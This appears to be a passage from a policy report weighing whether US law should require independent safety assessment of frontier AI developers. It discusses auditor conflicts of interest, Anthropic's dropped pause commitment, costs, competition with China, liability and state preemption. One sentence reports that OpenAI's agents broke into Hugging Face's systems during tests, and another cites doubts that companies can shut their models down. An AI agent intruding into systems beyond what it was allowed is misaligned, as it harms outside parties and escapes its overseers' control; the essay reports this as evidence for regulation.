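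Koivula and Tlaie suggest requiring assessors to move on after a fixed period with one company. Gujarat's old audit system had such a limit, but false reporting was still widespread. Rotation makes long friendships between auditors and companies less likely, but a departing auditor can still want a reputation for being easy to work with.

**Refusing payment.** METR relies on donations and does not accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This policy protects it from the pressure that distorted Andersen's judgement, and METR has used its freedom to publish harsh reviews. The whole field probably could not rely on donations, which Koivula and Tlaie call unpredictable and too small for the purpose. METR also depends on developers for large amounts of free computing to run its tests. It could pay for the computing from its larger budget, but it would still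 need developers to grant access to unreleased models.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move from a developer to an assessor or back. These would make assessors less likely to write a favorable report in the hope of a job, but they would also exclude some of the best-qualified people when there are already too few. If 40 people could lead a biological assessment and 15 had left a developer within the past year, a 12-month rule would leave 25. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

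A ban on holding a developer's shares would exclude fewer experts and address a more direct conflict of interest, but it would still exclude former employees who are not allowed to sell their shares. The assessor could let them explain technical matters to the team without voting on its conclusions.

**Government assessors.** Officials do not need a developer's repeat business, and a law can give them access that a private assessor must ask for. Government inspectors exposed PIP. But governments have reasons to go easy on a successful national industry, and they can lose interest. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's new official without a Senate vote, so a new Secretary could change how strictly the office supervises assessors. AISI has the expertise but depends on developers to grant access voluntarily, which they do not always do. The EU's unit has the legal power but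 few staff.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September 2026 asking developers to use assessors who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several groups of assessors, each with the same access as the developer's own safety staff. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

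Using several groups would keep developers from benefiting by shopping around for an assessor. If all three assessors examined Heron and published their findings, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one objected, and the developer could not hide the objection by choosing another assessor. The public would still have to decide which assessor was right, but it would know they disagreed. The letter's plan also requires three teams when developers already struggle to find one, so regulators might reserve it for the few models whose first assessment leaves serious doubt.

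## Should these duties be required by law?

Assessors have so far got inside developers by invitation, and a developer can stop inviting them. A legal duty would take that choice away. The argument for one has four premises:

1. When a frontier model causes harm, much of the cost falls on people outside the company that built it.
2. Those people cannot check what the company tells them about safety.
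3. Competition punishes a company that slows down to be careful.
4. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

If all four are true, developers will take more risk than the public would accept, and promises alone will not stop them.

There is some evidence for the first premise. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests in which Hugging Face took no part. In a disaster, the gap between the total damage and the developer's loss would be wider, because shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, is worth $20 billion, and Heron has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, but the company's expected loss is only $20 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million would bring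 society an expected net gain of $150 million but leave shareholders $30 million worse off on average. Harm on this scale is still a forecast. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

Gillian Hadfield supports the second premise in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), arguing that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Her example is the June dispute between the government and Anthropic over the danger of Claude Fable 5, which no neutral body could settle. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report also supports the premise, because readers of the public version would have thought the company's monitoring was stronger than it was.

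The evidence on competition is mixed. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a substantial concession, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Many things affect one day's trading, and any loss of customers would take months to appear, but there was no clear sign that investors objected to the delay.

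### Anthropic's pause commitment

The fourth premise had a clear test on February 24, 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause training. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commitment always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended it to any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

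Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Stronger models would need some safeguards that no company could provide alone. RAND, a US research organisation, says that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". US federal policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

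These reasons rested on the argument that if a careful company paused alone, its least careful rivals would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise because it expected this situation. Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the company had an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

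Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public but non-binding safety goals, along with a promise to try to match a rival's better measures where the cost is similar. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, then decided that openly dropping the earlier promise was better than keeping one the company would not honour. They still feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

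The episode supports the premise, since Anthropic's own board approved the change and no outsider could prevent it. The November delay shows that a company may also be more careful than it has promised, but outsiders could not have relied on that delay, and Anthropic alone will decide in January whether to extend it.

A law would address only some of Anthropic's reasons. If every American developer had the same duty, a careful developer would lose less by waiting. But a law can't make an ambiguous biology test clear, or give developers the means to meet a security standard that is not yet achievable. It could even strengthen the incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer make that judgement.

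The electricity industry offers a precedent for making such duties mandatory. *AI Audits*, a policy memo, recounts that American grid operators largely policed their own reliability rules until the blackout of August 2003. The official US and Canadian inquiry concluded that compliance had to be mandatory, and Congress later backed the rules with penalties.

### Cost and delay

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei also compares AI to cars, aviation and medicines, according to Quartz (2026). But a month of review takes up a much larger share of a frontier model's useful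 life than of an aircraft's.

Assessors' fees are a minor part of the cost. The table compares them with the minimum spending that would trigger the FRONTIER Act's duties. The fees used are $1 million a year for a compliance audit and $5 million for an adequacy assessment, in line with the rough estimates from Brundage and colleagues.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum AI spending over 36 months | $1 billion | $10 billion |
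| Outside scrutiny required | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment |
| Assumed fees per year | $1 million | $6 million |
| Fees over 36 months, as a share of that spending | 0.3% | 0.18% |

The fees don't include the cost of the developer's own staff time. Even if that cost were ten times the fees, the total for the smallest covered developer would be about 3% of its spending.

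Delay can cost much more. In August, Kahn reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If a new model would raise the revenue of a company that size by 10%, each month of delay would cost it about $540 million in revenue. Customers would also wait longer for the model's benefits, such as help finding and repairing security flaws.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that delays a model's release until a regulator accepts its safety case than against the FRONTIER Act, whose six-monthly assessments do not delay releases. Submitting the safety case in stages would shorten the wait only if there were enough reviewers.

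The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave a far larger figure in 2025, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

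### Rules before the science is ready

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Lawmakers who acted now might write weak tests into law, or demand proof that nobody can supply. Supporters of regulation accept much of this. Hadfield, for example, writes that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe.

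The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem by leaving methods to licensed assessors. Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed this approach in April 2023 as "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argues that this system can adapt as models change, and that competition will reward good assessors because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. However, developers may also want lenient assessors, and the threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if officials can recognise poor work.

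Hadfield goes further and argues that a mandate would help produce the missing science, because guaranteed demand would attract money and talented people to a field that now depends on a few small organisations. This is plausible, but the first developers and assessors under the law would work with immature methods.

Parts of the bill are also less flexible than King's praise implies. He wants officials to be able to lower its computing threshold as well as raise it, and suggests that the law should also cover models that score highly on official benchmarks.

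Legislators could start with duties that need little new science, such as giving assessors access, reporting incidents and checking that test environments are properly sealed. Judgements about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable could come later. Waiting for better methods also has a drawback, because developers would keep releasing models and judging them with the same weak tests.

### Advantage to the largest companies

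Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, calls Amodei's plan a smart version of a very dangerous idea. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that companies with large legal teams end up writing the rules aimed at them and shutting out everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei has promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals.

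Thresholds address the cost part of this objection. A startup with $20 million in funding would have no audit duty under the FRONTIER Act, and a company that has spent $1 billion on development can afford an auditor. But where the thresholds are set also affects who gains. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with no sales would escape adequacy assessments however much it spent. King calls this a loophole and wants meeting either the revenue or the spending threshold to be enough for the top tier. Anthropic's framework already works that way. According to Baker Botts, it would cover any developer of very large models that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An either-or test is better for safety, because a model can be dangerous before it earns anything, and it would also bind a well-funded new rival sooner.

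Large companies' influence over the rules is harder to deal with, and keeping the rules voluntary does not solve the problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the White House Accord but points out that smaller companies had no say when the largest ones agreed to its terms.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Cato has a similar worry about the Accord, which sets no limits on how the government may punish a company. Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to members of Congress in the autumn, would let only the Commerce Department act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would also have to be foreseeable and imminent. Under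 the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an order first and defend it at a hearing afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies better against political abuse, but the approval could come too late to stop a fast-moving cyberattack.

### Competition with China

President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and help China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This worry grew in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

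Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 30-day review would equal 8% to 17% of that lead, or a third if the lead were only three months. But a developer can train its next model while assessors examine the current one, so delaying a release does not necessarily shorten the lead in development.

The China objection is much stronger against rules that delay training or internal use than against an assessment before release. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, and to block training when abilities pass certain levels without matching progress on safety. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead.

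Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. These measures depend on the government. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

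Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing for both closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. An American law could stop American companies from offering an untested Chinese model, but it could hardly stop people from downloading one. A duty on American developers would therefore do little about the danger from foreign models. It could still protect the American lead if assessors checked how well each company guards its weights, since a thief who stole them could wipe out months of advantage in a day.

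### A legal shield, or false comfort

Cato asks whether a company that passes its audit can expect the government not to sue. If so, a weak audit would be worse than none, because it would protect the company without protecting the public. Cato also argues that audits would help courts tell a reckless company from one that had a true accident. But a clean report alone would not show whether the company was careful or its assessor missed something.

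Amodei proposes that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with the new rules. Compliance would then give no formal legal protection, though a favourable report might still impress a jury. If reports stated how long the assessor had and what the company refused to show, a thin assessment would protect the company less.

False comfort can also affect the company's staff and the public. *AI Audits* warns that companies may end up managing the paperwork instead of the risk. It recommends measuring results, such as the number of incidents and how quickly the company fixes them, and having someone independent rerun a sample of tests. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, raised a more basic doubt in September. He told Amodei that outside evaluation would have limited effect "if you can't control your models", according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly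 far enough* (2026). He asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off.

A compliance audit is the type of assessment most likely to mislead, because the public may take "passed its audit" to mean "safe". That would be a reason for the law to also require an adequacy assessment, or at least to stop companies from advertising a compliance audit as an adequacy assessment.

### Other ways to reach the same end

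A government that accepts the four premises could still choose a different remedy.

| Remedy | When it works | What enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Before and after release | Reputation, and perhaps consumer-protection law | Companies can refuse to sign, or lower their promises |
| Transparency rules alone | Before release | Fines for missing or false disclosures | No outsider checks the evidence |
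| Liability | Mostly after harm | Lawsuits, and prosecution in some proposals | Damage may exceed what a company can pay |
| Direct government testing | Before release | A statute and a budget | Model tests reveal little about the company's conduct |

Cato prefers the voluntary route because companies can pick auditors without government licences and adapt as the technology changes. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, could punish a signatory that breaks its public promises. But FTC enforcement would presumably not stop a company from replacing a promise with a weaker one for the future, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Cato also accepts that a new laboratory that never signed might have no obligations until a court decided that the Accord had become standard practice.

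Requiring only transparency has the advantages that California and New York have already passed such rules and that they cost companies little. Anthropic once championed this approach, but by June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, was arguing that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". Publication gives critics something to examine, but the company still chooses which evidence to publish.

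Liability needs no licensing office, and it uses the company's knowledge of its own products. Two bills would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026): the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Representative Ro Khanna also wants criminal penalties. Lawsuits work best for harms large enough to be worth suing over and small enough for the company to pay for. Heron's developer, worth $20 billion, could not pay for $200 billion of damage, and money would not restore lives. Liability would still work well alongside compulsory assessment, because an assessor's report would give a court evidence of what the company knew.

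**Direct government testing.** Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to test and verify models. Hadfield prefers licensed private assessors because she thinks they can develop the science still needed for assessments faster than an agency can. King would fund CAISI heavily to develop shared methods but leave regulation to others, since CAISI has no legal authority to regulate. Amodei would accept testing by either government agencies or assessors they license. Testing alone would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026, such as the decision at OpenAI to continue a hacking test after an alert.

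### Who wants what

Amodei's position has moved furthest. Williams and Freund argued in March that if competition was the problem, Anthropic's reasoning implied that it should push harder for regulation. By November, Amodei was saying that voluntary action by individual companies would not be enough and that he intended to make such legislation a priority as chief executive, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

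The FRONTIER Act's provision for licensed assessors is the first federal audit mandate OpenAI has backed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company has not endorsed the whole bill. In the same article, Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, doubts that developers will take strong enough measures "without the government stepping in".

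Fathom also supports the bill, but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

| Party | Position on compulsory assessment | Aim or interest |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Prefers voluntary audits | Fast growth and a lead over China |
| Cato Institute | Prefers the Accord, with unlicensed auditors | Limited government |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Supports the FRONTIER Act, with wider thresholds | Federal rules that leave companies room to adapt |
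| Fathom | Supports the Act, with earlier powers to intervene | Its own idea is at the centre of the bill; it takes no corporate donations |
| OpenAI | Supports audits, not the whole bill | The law would bind it and its rivals |
| Anthropic | Wants mandatory testing and power to block dangerous models | The law would bind it and its rivals; it has built its reputation on safety |
| CCIA | Campaigns mainly for one national set of rules | Lower costs for its member companies |
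| PauseAI UK | Wants government to take the lead | Slower AI development |

The companies' interests do not make their arguments wrong. A developer that wants to be careful has good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules, and so does one that expects to comply more cheaply than they will. It is hard to tell from public statements which motive a developer has. The details of a bill are better evidence, particularly who may block a model and which companies fall under the thresholds.

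### The separate dispute over state law

Much of the opposition to federal AI bills concerns preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, and has little to do with auditing. Congress could require audits without preempting state laws, or preempt them without requiring anything.

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add a ban to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

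In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte combined the two questions in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside assessments every six months and barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause.

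The FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft, kept the outside assessments but would override state law on fewer subjects. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had called the draft "net-negative as written" but the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Trahan and Obernolte changed other things too, but Bullock's reversal suggests that audits were not the main obstacle. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported outside auditing.

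Companies can reasonably complain about differing state laws, since they may have to present the same evidence in several formats and on different timetables. *AI Audits* suggests that a developer could build one file around the EU's Model Report and add what each state requires. That would work for duplicate requirements but not for contradictory ones.

Anthropic has had trouble with the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Its own draft bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, told critics that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised clearer protection for state rules on evaluators and shutting models down. Mowshowitz answered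 in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was not the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had always set as its condition for preemption. By November 30 Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### Public opinion and the next Congress

In a Quinnipiac University poll, most Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the figure as 86%. In the same poll, 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47% wanted to slow it, and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

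In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll that made 1,277 adults choose, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Quinnipiac question mentioned slower development, which makes its result more convincing. But people can favour independent standards without having a view on who should choose the auditor or whether state laws should survive, which are the points legislators disagree on.

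Lau and colleagues report that the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump can still veto bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. They would normally need four Senate Republicans to end debate on a bill.

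Any bill that has not passed by early January expires, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already rewriting it. On November 19 she released an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

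Her rewrite should please Democrats and the states, but it gives up the relief from state rules that many companies and the White House wanted from a federal law. That makes Trump less likely to sign it, unless pressure from voters or another serious incident changes his mind. He might more easily accept a narrower law that turned the Accord's promises into duties, since the Accord already allows for that.

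Other Democrats want more than audits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Lieu plans a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. Scott Wiener, a state legislator who wrote several of California's AI laws, enters the House in January with a plan that includes independently verified safety standards. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take issues away from their committees.

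States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and California's proposals are ready for its legislature.
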